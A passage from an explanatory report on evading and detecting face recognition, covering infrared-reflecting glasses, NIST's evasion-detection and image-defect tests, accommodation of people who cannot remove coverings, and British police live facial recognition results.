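Here $E$ is the brightness of the area behind the lens and $C$ the brightness of the cheek, in the near-infrared picture (nir) and the visible-light picture (vis). Dividing by the cheek's brightness cancels out the strength of the lamp and the camera's exposure. If a person wears ordinary clear glasses and the area around the eyes is 80% as bright as the cheek in both pictures, $R$ is 1. If the same person puts on lenses that reflect 75% of near-infrared light, the eye area falls to about 5% of the cheek's brightness in the near-infrared picture, and $R$ drops to about 0.06. Stray light and glare would raise this number in practice, but the gap between 0.06 and 1 leaves a lot of room to set a threshold.

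The operator needs two cameras, or one that can record both bands, and the two pictures must line up. If the person turns their head between the two pictures, the software may compare an eye with an eyebrow. Lining them up is easier at a gate where people stand still than at a shop entrance.

A system with only a near-infrared camera can look for the dark lenses, or for an overexposed band where a reflective frame would be. It will also pick up glare from the lamp on ordinary glasses, shadows over deep-set eyes, and reflective strips on cyclists' helmets. Without a colour picture, the software can't check whether the eyes were clearly visible to other people in the room.

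Depth cameras can also help detect these lenses. A camera that projects dots and measures where they land gets no usable reading where the lenses deflect the dots, which leaves two lens-shaped holes in an otherwise complete depth image of the face. Ordinary lenses can also deflect some dots, so the detector would need to learn how large the holes usually are for people wearing plain glasses.

Finally, the system can count failed captures. This needs no new equipment, but it is the least specific of the four signals. Three failures in a row may mean a coated lens, a dirty camera, or low sun behind the person's head. Repeated failures are enough reason to send a member of staff over, but not to tell them they are dealing with an evader.

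None of the tests of these glasses measured how often a system detects them. A useful test would report a separate missed-attack rate (APCER) for each product, because reflecting lenses, absorbing lenses and reflective frames produce different images. It would also report the false-flag rate (BPCER) for people wearing ordinary prescription glasses. A vendor can't derive either rate from the percentage of light the coating reflects.

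An operator whose cameras use only visible light does not need to detect the coating, because those cameras can still recognise people wearing it. Staff could look for the pink sheen, but Zenni says its appearance varies with lens tint and lighting. Other makers try to avoid any visible sign. Solir's general manager told the press that the company wanted its designs "to blend in".

### Comfort, privacy and evasion

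Many people who wear these lenses aren't trying to hide. Doud reports that, according to Zenni's director of digital innovation, the company designed the coating to make glasses more comfortable outdoors. Zenni also includes it at no extra cost in EyeQLenz, a lens that darkens in sunlight, so some customers have it only because they wanted the tint. Solir's announcement puts eye protection before privacy, and two of its models meet an impact-resistance standard for work. PetaPixel reports that the lens technology was originally for cannabis growers who wanted to block the artificial light in their greenhouses.

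Wearing infrared-reflecting lenses is an attack only if the wearer intends to evade recognition, so flagging a commuter who bought them for comfort counts as a false flag, even if the detector was right about the coating. If 1% of the 10,000 people who use an entrance each day wear coated lenses for innocent reasons, a detector that spots every coated lens will raise 100 false flags a day, and better sensors can't reduce that number.

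The flag should therefore describe what went wrong with the capture, such as "eyes not visible in infrared", so that the guard knows what to fix. A flag labeled "suspected evasion" could lead the guard to confront someone who is just wearing reading glasses. The guard can ask the person to remove the glasses for a second picture, as with sunglasses. People with strong prescriptions may not see well without their glasses, so the guard should let them stand still for the picture and put the glasses back on before they walk through.

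Some wearers do want to avoid recognition, and they can have good reasons. PetaPixel quotes Kerin Rose Gold, a New York designer of patterned sunglasses, who says she isn't going to do anything wrong and reasonably asks why anyone is tracking her in the sushi aisle without permission. A shopper can avoid being tracked through her phone by leaving it at home, but a notice about face recognition at the door gives her only the choice of shopping somewhere else. Mistaken matches also do serious harm. CaraComp reports that police arrested Porcha Woodruff at her Detroit home when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours over a carjacking she had nothing to do with. In Biometric Update's *Reflectacles develops eyewear to bypass facial recognition systems*, the data scientist Rajiv Shah describes wearing such glasses as "kind of a political speech", a way of getting other people to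 think about surveillance.

Someone might also wear ID Guard lenses to stop others from impersonating them to a face recognition system. Notebookcheck reports that a criminal could scan a person's face with a hidden infrared projector and camera, and that the security company Bkav has used scanned faces to print masks that unlocked the iPhones it tested.

Operators also have a reasonable case for asking everyone for a clear picture. A laboratory with infrared door cameras needs to know who is coming in, and the lenses hide a dismissed employee's eyes as well as anyone else's. The operator can't tell a wearer's intent from the picture. Zenni accepts part of this argument. It doesn't guarantee anonymity, and it makes customers responsible for obeying anti-masking laws and private property rules that prohibit such eyewear.

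This case is much stronger at a door than on a street, because someone at the laboratory door has asked to come in and can expect to show who they are. Stopping a passer-by, who hasn't asked for anything, because a camera couldn't capture her eyes amounts to an identity check for wearing glasses. If the camera records visible light, the operator can't even cite a failed capture as the reason for stopping her.

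### The passcode

If Face ID can't recognise someone wearing infrared-reflecting glasses, the iPhone asks for the passcode. The owner can enter it, or take off the glasses and try again, while a thief who doesn't know the code stays locked out. This works without detecting the coating or deciding why the person was wearing it.

Other gates can copy this with a PIN or an officer, but the fallback has to be about as hard to get past as the face check, because anyone can trigger it by wearing $70 sunglasses. If an office's fallback is a door code that everybody knows, an intruder needs only the code, however good the cameras are.

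A watchlist system cannot use a passcode when face recognition fails. If these lenses cause an operator's cameras to miss faces at night, the cheapest remedy may be better lighting, which lets the cameras stay in colour mode and record the eyes through the coating.

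## NIST's tests of evasion detectors and sunglasses checks

A watchlist system can't use a passcode when face recognition fails, so it needs software that detects when something is hiding a face. NIST has tested two kinds. One is designed to distinguish attacks from genuine captures. The other looks for specific defects in a picture, such as sunglasses or closed eyes, regardless of the reason for them. NIST published its first results on both in September 2023.

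### The evasion test

In early 2023, 45 developers sent NIST 82 algorithms. All were designed to detect impersonation, but only 27 were also designed to detect evasion. Ngan and colleagues ran them on about 20,000 attack captures and 21,000 genuine ones. NIST doesn't seem to have run a later round, so these results remain its current figures on evasion, although the software is now more than three years old.

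The test used nine types of attack, all publicly documented. The researchers had planned to keep secret which nine they used so that developers couldn't tune their software to the test. After seeing the results, they named the three that several developers could detect well: flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, surgical or fabric protective face masks, and photographs held up to the camera on paper or a tablet. They still identify the other six only by number.

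NIST reports the missed-attack rate (APCER) and the false-flag rate (BPCER), both defined in ISO/IEC 30107-3, part of the standard on presentation attack detection. Changing an algorithm's threshold can lower one rate while raising the other, so a fair comparison has to fix one of them. NIST first sets the threshold so that the algorithm wrongly flags 1% of genuine images (about 212 of the 21,218 stills), then counts the attacks it misses. This figure is useful where evaders are rare and stopping innocent people is a serious problem, as at a station entrance. NIST also sets the threshold so that the algorithm misses only 1% of attacks, then counts the genuine images it flags. This second figure is useful where one intruder could do great harm and a guard can check people at the door, as at a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses.

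The table gives the best evasion result for each attack type. The two records for the same type often come from different algorithms. The last column shows results for four algorithms working together.

| Attack type | Attack stills | Lowest miss rate at 1% false flags | Lowest false-flag rate at 1% misses | Miss rate of four combined, at 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unnamed) | 3,310 | 13% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
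| 2 (unnamed) | 105 | 12% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 3, silicone mask | 207 | 5% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 4 (unnamed) | 619 | 62% | 19.1% | 26% |
| 5 (unnamed) | 256 | 0% | 0.05% | 4% |
| 6, protective mask | 1,209 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 (unnamed) | 4,629 | 14% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 8, photo or screen | 1,417 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 8, zoomed in | 1,417 | 6% | 5.2% | 15% |
| 9 (unnamed) | 6,473 | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

The best algorithms missed none of the 1,209 protective masks, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.25%. But the test counts every masked face as an attack, so an algorithm can get a perfect score just by detecting masks. Such an algorithm would also flag people who wear masks for medical reasons, including many in a hospital waiting room.

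Type 4 attacks were at the other extreme, with even the best algorithm missing 62% of them at a 1% false-flag rate. For type 1, the lowest miss rate at the same false-flag rate was 13%. When misses were reduced to 1%, the lowest false-flag rate rose to 15.1%, which would wrongly flag about 1,500 people a day at an entrance with 10,000 daily visitors.

No single product achieved all the results in the table. An algorithm from the Korean developer Kakao Brain had the lowest miss rate on types 1, 2, 5 and 7, but it missed 57% of silicone masks and 82% of type 4 attacks. Lower-ranked algorithms often did much worse than the best ones. On type 5, Kakao Brain's two algorithms missed 0% and 2%, and the next best missed 34%. On type 1, the tenth-best algorithm missed 55%. NIST gives the example of a banned card counter who returns to a casino in disguise. The casino's chance of noticing him would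 depend heavily on his disguise and the casino's software.

To detect photo attacks, some of the algorithms relied on seeing the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it, which are visible in the ordinary version of the attack. When Ngan and colleagues zoomed in so that neither was visible, the lowest miss rate rose from 0.9% to 6%.

### Why one pair of numbers can mislead

Alice Biometrics, a Spanish developer, had the best algorithm for silicone masks by the second measure, missing 1% of them at a false-flag rate of only 1.4%. By the first measure, which sets the false-flag rate at 1%, it ranked outside the top ten. The tenth-placed algorithm missed 68% of the masks, so Alice's missed at least that many. A buyer who compared products only at the 1% rate would have rejected the one that did best at a slightly looser setting.

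A sudden jump like this can occur because NIST counts an image as an attack if the algorithm can't process it. In the impersonation test, an iProov algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images used with type 1, so its false-flag rate couldn't fall as low as 1%. NIST recorded a miss rate of 100% at that setting, which put the algorithm joint last. By the other measure, it ranked first of all 82, with a false-flag rate of 6.9%. Whether it is a good product depends on what the operator does when the software can't process an image. A gate, for example, can take another one.

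Operators should therefore ask vendors for the full curve of misses against false flags, and for the share of images the software failed to process. They should also expect somewhat worse results in use, because NIST set each threshold using the test images after the algorithms had scored them. An operator must choose a threshold beforehand, and one that gives 1% false flags on NIST's images may give 3% at a dim entrance.

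### Impersonation detectors did better on the same attacks

Several of the nine types appeared in both the impersonation and evasion tests, because a person who looks like someone else also no longer looks like themselves. Impersonation detectors generally did better on these types than evasion detectors. At a 1% false-flag rate, the best impersonation detector missed no silicone masks, while the best evasion detector missed 5%. For type 4, the best miss rates were 13% for impersonation detectors and 62% for evasion detectors.

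Part of the gap may exist because only a third of the algorithms attempted evasion. But it also appears within single products. CyberLink's best algorithm missed 1% of silicone masks when it was looking for impersonation and 60% when it was looking for evasion, on the same 207 pictures. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aimed the two functions at different kinds of attack. (On type 4 the gap disappears by the second measure, where the lowest false-flag rates were 20.0% for impersonation and 19.1% for evasion.)

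A watchlist operator could reasonably run both functions, even though its concern is evasion. If each wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, together they wrongly flag at most 2%. Running both would help with silicone masks, but there is no evidence that it would help with types 2, 5, 6 and 9, which NIST used only in the evasion test.

### Adding the scores of four algorithms

Ngan and colleagues also tried score fusion, which means combining the scores of several algorithms into one. They used the simplest method, adding the scores:

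$$S = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4$$

If one algorithm gives a score of 0.9 on NIST's scale of −1 to +1, indicating near certainty of an attack, and the other three give −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, indicating mild doubt, the total is 0.4. One high score can therefore outweigh three slightly negative ones, which helps when the algorithms miss different attacks, as these did. The researchers then set a new threshold for the total to keep false flags at 1%. Flagging everyone whom any of the four algorithms flagged could have raised false flags to 4%.

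Fusion beat the best single algorithm on most evasion types. It cut misses from 14% to 1.7% on type 7 and from 62% to 26% on type 4. It did worse than the best single algorithm on type 5 and on zoomed-in photos, where it combined one or two good algorithms with others that performed poorly.

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose four algorithms that had done well on at least one attack type and then tested the combination on the same images. An operator would also have to pay four vendors and wait for all four evasion detectors, which typically took 0.3, 1.1, 2.0 and 3.3 seconds per image on NIST's server. Even if the detectors ran in parallel, a person walking at normal speed would move more than four metres before the slowest one finished. Newer hardware would shorten the wait, and it matters less at a gate, where people are standing still.

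### Video helped some algorithms

NIST tested whether video made detection easier by comparing 747 short videos with still photos, one from the same session as each video. Video usually helped in the impersonation test, but the results for evasion were mixed. With the false-flag rate fixed at 1%, seven of the ten leading algorithms missed fewer evasion attacks on video, and the miss rate of Kakao Brain's best algorithm fell from 11% to 4%. With the miss rate fixed instead, only three of the ten had a lower false-flag rate on video. One of Aware's algorithms did worse on both measures, with its miss rate rising from 68% to 81% and its false-flag rate from 51% to 72%.

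Only 209 of the videos showed evasion attacks, and only ten of those showed silicone masks, so small differences between algorithms mean little. Video also costs more to store and process than still images, so an operator should ask for a vendor's results on both before paying for video.

### False flags by race and sex

An evasion detector that wrongly flags one group more than others would send more of that group's innocent members to be checked. To look for this, Ngan and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 3% of white men, then calculated the rate for white women and for Black and Asian men and women at the same threshold. The rates varied by algorithm, and no group had consistently higher rates across all of them.

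This doesn't help an operator much, because an operator buys one algorithm, which may treat groups unequally even if the industry as a whole has no consistent bias. The researchers expected the uncertainty in these rates to be small, but there were only 665 pictures of Asian men. If an algorithm flagged 20 of them, or 3%, the true rate could be from about 2% to 4.6%. They also didn't break down the false flags by whether people wore glasses or headscarves, although people who wear them are the most likely to have a problem with accessory detection.

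### What the evasion test left out

The algorithms analysed archived pictures and videos, so they could not prompt anyone to blink or turn their head, or use a near-infrared lamp, depth sensor or flashing light. Every picture came from a fixed colour camera, so the test could not measure how well the cross-spectral method finds coated lenses.

Nothing in the report indicates that the six unnamed types included printed attack frames or coated lenses, so a vendor's NIST result does not prove that it can detect either. The test also does not cover attackers who prepare for a particular detector, and research detectors did badly against such attackers.

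### Checking for sunglasses, closed eyes and covered faces

Sunglasses can cause recognition errors even when the wearer isn't trying to hide. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that they make searches of a face database less accurate, and that training the recogniser on more pictures of people in sunglasses substantially reduces the errors. An operator that can't retrain its recogniser can at least check whether the person is wearing sunglasses.

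NIST's second test covers checks like this one. Its first edition had results for seven algorithms from five developers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, April 2024), the edition used for the results below, had results for 23 algorithms, although few of them attempted every check. According to the log in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, further editions followed until at least March 2025.

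Most of the algorithms NIST tested reliably detected glasses of any kind. The test used 279 police mugshots, and an algorithm counted as having detected glasses if it put their probability at 50% or more. Eleven of the 12 algorithms missed at most 1.6% of the people wearing glasses, while the twelfth missed 26.3%. Five never detected glasses on a bare face, and the other seven wrongly detected them on 4.2% to 12.5% of bare faces. These false-detection rates are rough estimates because they appear to come from only 24 bare faces, of which 12.5% would be three.

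This check treats clear glasses and sunglasses alike. Yang and colleagues also tested a separate check for sunglasses, but on only 40 pictures, which they sorted by whether the lenses were opaque, semi-opaque or transparent. They report a rank correlation, which would be −1 if the software's estimate fell steadily as the lenses became clearer, and 0 if the two were unrelated. Eight of the 13 algorithms scored between −0.68 and −0.82. Two from one developer scored 0.06, so their estimates were almost unrelated to how clear the lenses were.

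A rank correlation measures how well an algorithm orders lenses, but not how often it makes errors. An algorithm can put lenses in roughly the right order and still let many dark pairs through, depending on where the operator sets the threshold. Operators therefore can't use this edition to tell how many pairs of sunglasses a product will miss.

To check for closed eyes, the software measures how far each eye is open, takes the smaller of the two openings, and divides it by the distance from the chin to the point midway between the eyes:

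$$\text{eye openness}=\frac{\min(a_{\text{left}},\,a_{\text{right}})}{T_{\text{face}}}$$

Dividing by $T_{\text{face}}$ keeps the result from depending on how close the person is to the camera, and using the smaller eye opening makes the result zero if either eye is closed. The best two algorithms had an average error of 0.01 on 107 mugshots. True values only ran from 0 to a little over 0.1, so an error of 0.01 is good, but two other algorithms had an error of 0.06, which makes it hard to tell closed eyes from open ones.

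The occlusion check estimates how much of the face is covered. The current version defines the face as the area between the eyebrows and the chin. On 30 pictures, the best three algorithms were wrong by an average of 6 percentage points, and the worst by 26. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers with large errors on an earlier version of the check were probably using a different definition, for instance counting beards or glasses frames as coverings.

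Glasses frames don't count as occlusion under NIST's definition, so a printed attack frame would pass a correctly built occlusion check. It would also pass a check that the eyes are visible, because the lenses are clear. Of these checks, only the one for glasses of any kind would catch it, but that check would also flag everyone else who wears glasses.

NIST has no check for glare on lenses. The nearest is a check for overexposure, which the researchers tested by brightening whole mugshots with software. The best algorithms' scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the amount of brightening. A reflection that hides one eye affects a small part of the picture, so this result shows little about whether the algorithms would detect it.

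### ISO/IEC 29794-5 and OFIQ

These checks are related to ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard for measuring the quality of face images. The standard grew out of the rules for passport photographs and border systems, and it divides image quality into properties that software can check separately. Joyce Yang, who works on the NIST test, matched the checks in a draft of the standard to NIST's own in a presentation (Yang, 2023). The standard's "eyes visible" check corresponds to NIST's checks for sunglasses and eyeglasses together. The standard also has a check for head coverings, but NIST had no equivalent, so its results don't show how well software detects hats.

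Operators who want to try such checks can start with OFIQ, an open-source program that serves as the standard's reference implementation, a working version developers can compare their own with. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) reports that OFIQ uses NIST-tested components from the German company secunet. The open-eyes component was one of the two with an error of 0.01, and the occlusion component was among the three best. Yang lists no separate OFIQ component for detecting glasses or sunglasses, so NIST's figures for those two checks don't apply to OFIQ.

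OFIQ also gives each picture an overall quality score. NIST tests whether such scores predict recognition failures. It takes a set of border photographs in which 1% of same-person comparisons fail, then discards the 1% of photographs with the lowest scores. If the scores predicted failures perfectly, none would remain. Some always remain, because the software gives decent scores to some pictures that the recogniser can't match. In January 2025 NIST added a harder set of pictures from airport kiosks.

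Progress has been slow. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reports that when NIST resumed its evaluations in September 2025, after a break of about a month, several algorithms from 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in more than one category. These rankings use overall scores, so they don't show whether sunglasses checks have improved.

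For evasion, an overall score is less useful than the separate checks. A low score can warn the operator that a match is likely to fail, but it could come from blur, darkness or a scarf, and the person at the gate can only fix the problem if the system identifies it.

### Asking whether the eyes are visible

A check for visible eyes only has to determine whether the eyes show in the picture, not whether the person meant to hide them. Staff can look at the picture and see whether the software was correct. An operator can apply the same rule to everyone, so a guard doesn't have to decide who looks suspicious. At a watchlist camera, the system can record a person in dark glasses as unchecked rather than as not on the list.

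The number of people in sunglasses stays the same. On a sunny day the check may stop hundreds of them, and they will find this annoying whatever message the screen shows. The check also misses any disguise that leaves the eyes clear, including silicone masks and printed frames. An operator worried about these disguises also needs an attack detector, or has to ask everyone to take off their glasses.

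### Recapture before review

The software can sometimes request a second picture without involving staff. In Yang's passport photograph example, the program detects glasses and immediately displays "Remove eyeglasses".

Whether recapture is cheaper than sending the first picture to a reviewer depends on three quantities. Let $r$ be the staff time for a recapture, $v$ the staff time for a review, and $s$ the share of cases that the new picture settles. Trying a recapture first takes on average

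$$r+(1-s)\,v$$

which is less than $v$ whenever $r < s\,v$. Suppose a guard needs 10 seconds to ask for a second picture, a review takes 60 seconds, and the second picture settles 80% of cases. Recapture first then takes 22 seconds per case instead of 60. At a gate with a screen that gives the instruction, $r$ is close to zero and the saving is larger.

At a shop door, trying recapture first can take longer than going straight to human review. If a member of staff needs a minute to catch up with a customer and explain the problem, recapture first takes 72 seconds. Even then, review may not be the better choice, because the reviewer sees the same covered face that the software couldn't identify. A person may recognise somebody from the jaw and mouth, but often the reviewer can only conclude that the picture isn't good enough, and then someone has to ask for another one anyway.

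Checks that are too strict waste this saving. NIST distinguishes between rejecting a good picture, which adds cost, and accepting a bad one, which leads to recognition errors later. A system that keeps rejecting good pictures will have people taking their glasses off and putting them back on until they give up. Limiting people to two or three attempts before a member of staff takes over avoids this, and also stops evaders from repeatedly submitting bad pictures in the hope that the system will accept one.

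### People who can't take the item off

Some people have medical reasons to keep sunglasses or a mask on. Bright light may be painful after eye surgery or during a migraine, and someone with a weak immune system may not want to lower a mask in a crowded hall. Others cover their head or face for religious reasons. The law on what an operator may demand differs by country, but a well-designed check can avoid many conflicts over removing these items.

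The first step is to ask people to uncover only the parts of the face that the recogniser needs. NIST's occlusion check ignores the forehead, so a turban or headscarf that leaves the face open from the eyebrows down should not trigger it. If a system keeps flagging headscarves, the operator should change the check before asking women to uncover their hair. Some recognisers can match a person wearing a medical mask from the upper half of the face, although usually with more errors.

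A face veil is harder to handle because it hides most of the features the software compares. The operator can offer a private room and a female member of staff, and tell the woman beforehand who will see the picture and how long the system will keep it. A dimmer spot and a few seconds without dark glasses may be enough for someone with sensitive eyes. Staff don't need to know the diagnosis, and they shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of evasion.

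Some people will still be unable to give a usable picture. NIST mentions switching to another biometric when a face image's quality is too low, and an officer at a staffed gate can inspect an identity document instead. An evader can also claim a medical reason for not giving a usable picture, so the alternative needs to be as strict as any other fallback.

A shop with a watchlist camera has no such alternative. If a customer can't remove her dark glasses, the system should record that it could not check her, and the staff should let her in.

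## British police: live alerts and database searches

Police cameras on a busy street have the same problem as shop cameras, because most people walk past without stopping and some wear dark glasses. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use face recognition more than any other British force. They use it in two ways. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist while officers wait nearby. In retrospective recognition, staff compare a picture of someone from CCTV or a phone with photographs of people police have arrested, after a crime has taken place.

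Staff review the results of both live alerts and database searches. An officer on the street has seconds to judge an alert, and can then ask the person who they are. An investigator reviewing search results has more time but can't question the person in the CCTV picture, or take a new picture if they were wearing a cap and scarf.

### From camera to officer

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists nearly 300 live deployments between January and mid-October 2026, most lasting four to six hours. All of them used a match threshold of 0.64. The watchlist grew from about 16,800 faces to nearly 18,600.

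On 9 April, police used live face recognition on Harlesden High Street in north-west London for almost six hours. The system compared each of about 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 17,849, or about 107 million comparisons in total. Nine comparisons scored high enough to raise an alert. Eight alerts were correct and one was false, and officers made four arrests. When a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system deletes its data immediately.

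British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, give the clearest account of what happens after an alert. They use NeoFace Watch at the same threshold of 0.64. The force says people must check each alert twice before anyone approaches the passer-by. Trained operators make the first check using laptops and handheld devices. An "engagement officer" makes the second and decides whether to speak to the person. If so, the officer confirms the person's identity using ordinary police powers. The second check isn't entirely independent, because the officer already knows that the system has declared a match. New Zealand supermarkets have tried a similar two-person rule.

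A correct alert may identify someone police only want to check on, not arrest. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham picked out a registered sex offender who was on the watchlist only so that officers could check whether he was obeying a court order. The order banned him from hiding his internet history. Officers found a private browsing app, and he received a 20-month sentence. Many such checks find nothing wrong. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, all 15 alerts were correct, but officers took no action on 12 of them.

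A police face recognition system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner, near London Bridge in 2024. According to South West Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. The software made the first mistake, but the officers continued to hold him even though his documents were far better evidence of his identity than the software's match.

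### Ten false alerts

The Met's annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the cameras scanned more than three million faces. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Of the ten people falsely flagged, officers didn't stop four, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 2,077 alerts at 203 deployments, with a threshold of at least 0.6 and typically 0.64.

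There were ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Some accounts give eight, probably because eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, as BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports. A motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives 12, but that figure covers the calendar year 2025.

The entries in the Met's log for 2026 add up to 17 confirmed false alerts among roughly 2,900 alerts by mid-October. These totals are approximate because the log contains some errors. For Catford on 10 September, for example, it lists 13 alerts but counts 13 as true and one as false. About 0.6% of the alerts were false, close to the 0.5% in the annual report.

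The Met prefer to give the false-alert rate as a share of faces scanned, which is 0.0003%. A passer-by can use this figure to judge the chance of a false alert, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that are false, which is about one in 200. British Transport Police confuse the two rates when they say that about one in 230,000 of the Met's "recognitions" is incorrect. That figure can only be a share of faces scanned, because the Met had just 2,077 alerts in the year.

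Either way, the software rarely raised false alerts. If the watchlist had about 17,000 faces in that year too, checking three million passers-by took about 51 billion comparisons, and only one in five billion produced a false alert. At the one-in-a-million false match rate (FMR) that Apple claims for its phones, the software would have produced about 51,000 false alerts.

We can learn less about the reviewers from this count. They spared at most four of the ten people a conversation with the police, and officers may have just lost sight of some of those four in the crowd. With only ten cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Controlled experiments are a much better guide to how well people review matches.

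The count of false alerts also depends on how staff classify alerts that nobody followed up. The 2026 log has about 50 "true alerts unconfirmed" and no "false alerts unconfirmed". It doesn't define these terms, but presumably officers never established who these people were. If so, staff seem to have recorded doubtful alerts as true. If a fifth of the 50 were false, the 2026 count would rise from the published 17 to 27, which is still low.

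Ten is also a small sample for judging racial bias, but it is large enough to cause concern. If half of all passers-by had been Black, which is well above the share in London, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about one time in 18. The Met reply that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the software and found it balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds they use. Even if the software is equally accurate for every group, a watchlist with many young Black men will produce more false alerts for young Black men, because false matches tend to occur between people who look alike. Where the police park the van matters too. According to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*, Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, objects that the Met have put cameras in areas with larger Black populations.

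### The people the cameras missed

The Met's log has columns for true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert.

The number of misses depends on the share of listed passers-by whom the system recognises. If that share is $t$ and there are $A$ true alerts, the number of misses is

$$M = A\,\frac{1-t}{t}$$

The annual report records 2,067 true alerts. If the system recognises 90% of listed people, it missed about 230 of them. If it recognises half, it missed 2,067. The police would have published the same numbers of alerts and arrests, and the same false-alert rate, in either case.

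The log shows that alerts are much more common in some places than in others. At Wood Green on 16 September, the cameras raised 15 alerts for 4,324 faces. At Leicester Square on 6 August, they raised one for 28,189. Leicester Square is full of tourists, so few people there may have been on the watchlist. Sunglasses and hats, which many people wear in August, may also have reduced the number of alerts, and the crowd may have hidden some faces from the cameras. POST lists crowded places, poor images and partly concealed faces among the things that make live recognition less accurate. The log doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

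NPL have also measured how often another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, misses people on its watchlist. The official summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, defines a "true positive identification rate", the chance that the system correctly identifies a person in the video whose picture is on the watchlist. The full test (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) covered a range of thresholds and watchlists of up to 180,000 faces, about ten times as many as the Met use.

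This rate is the $t$ in the formula above, but it applies only to people who look like those in the test video. A rate measured on volunteers with bare faces would be too high for a cold day when many people wear scarves. To measure the effect of evasion accessories, NPL would have to send volunteers past the camera in caps, sunglasses and masks, and report a separate rate for each.

The Met could also run its own small test at every deployment. If ten plain-clothes staff had put their pictures on the watchlist and walked past the cameras once at each deployment in 2026, the force would by now have almost 3,000 trials. Some of the staff could have worn hats. The test would cost little compared with the van and its officers, and it would give the force data to estimate how many matches the system misses.

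### Covering one's face is usually legal

People in Britain may generally cover their faces near a police camera. POST note an exception where police have made a "section 60AA order" because they believe people are wearing items as a disguise. British Transport Police say their trial is voluntary and that anyone who doesn't want to be scanned can take another route. Their public guidance covers the signs, the watchlist and data deletion, but not what an officer should do about a covered face.

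An accessory flag would be of limited use on an ordinary high street, because an officer could ask people to uncover their faces, but they could decline and walk on. Some of the people flagged would have covered their faces because they object to the cameras, which they are entitled to do. Where a section 60AA order is in force, the flag would be more useful because officers have a legal basis for acting on it. Elsewhere, it would be better to count covered faces than to send an officer to each person. If 3,000 of the 28,189 people at Leicester Square had covered their faces, for instance, the force would know from the count how many people the cameras had been unable to check.

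People who want to avoid the cameras don't need special glasses, because the Met publishes the date, time and place of each deployment beforehand and puts up signs on arrival. It has good reason to do so, since the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that covert use of automated recognition breaches the European Convention on Human Rights. But a wanted person who reads the notice can stay away, and the statistics won't include them.

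### Half a million faces on the railway

British Transport Police began a live facial recognition trial at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, and later announced its extension to the Underground in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one match, which was false, and led directly to no arrests.

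The Met ran a comparable trial in Croydon, south London, with 15 cameras fixed to street furniture. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 people. Arrests totalled more than 170 over six months, according to the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

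| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all live use, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon fixed cameras, six months | over 470,000 | 1 | over 170 |
| British Transport Police trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The railway trial had the fewest false alerts per face of the three, but it was also the only one that caught nobody. A system that never issued an alert would have no false alerts, so this measure alone doesn't show how well a system finds people.

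Big Brother Watch's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout* argues that the trial shows that replacing officers with AI surveillance does not make Londoners safer. This goes a little too far, because the result has at least two possible explanations. One is that nobody on the watchlist passed through the stations during the trial, in which case even perfect software would have found no one. The list contained only people of interest to British Transport Police whose custody photographs the force itself held. The other is that some of them did pass through and the cameras missed them, perhaps because of the light on the concourse, the angle of the cameras or what people were wearing.

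If the watchlist was the problem, the force could add people wanted by other forces, but if the cameras missed people, a longer watchlist would mostly add false alerts. The force could have found out which it was in the first week, before it had spent most of the money, by sending a few enrolled volunteers through the station.

The Met's arrests are much better evidence of benefit than its false-alert rate. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers arrested a man who had been wanted by the courts for almost ten years for harassing a woman. The police had not found him in that time, so they probably wouldn't have found him that week without the cameras.

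But such arrests are hard to count. For 2025, the Met's barrister told the High Court of 801 arrests "specifically as a result of LFR", according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives 1,135 arrests for the same year from "the technology", which the force uses both live and retrospectively. The Met also credits the Croydon cameras with a 12% fall in local crime. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so testing this claim requires a comparison with similar places that had no cameras.

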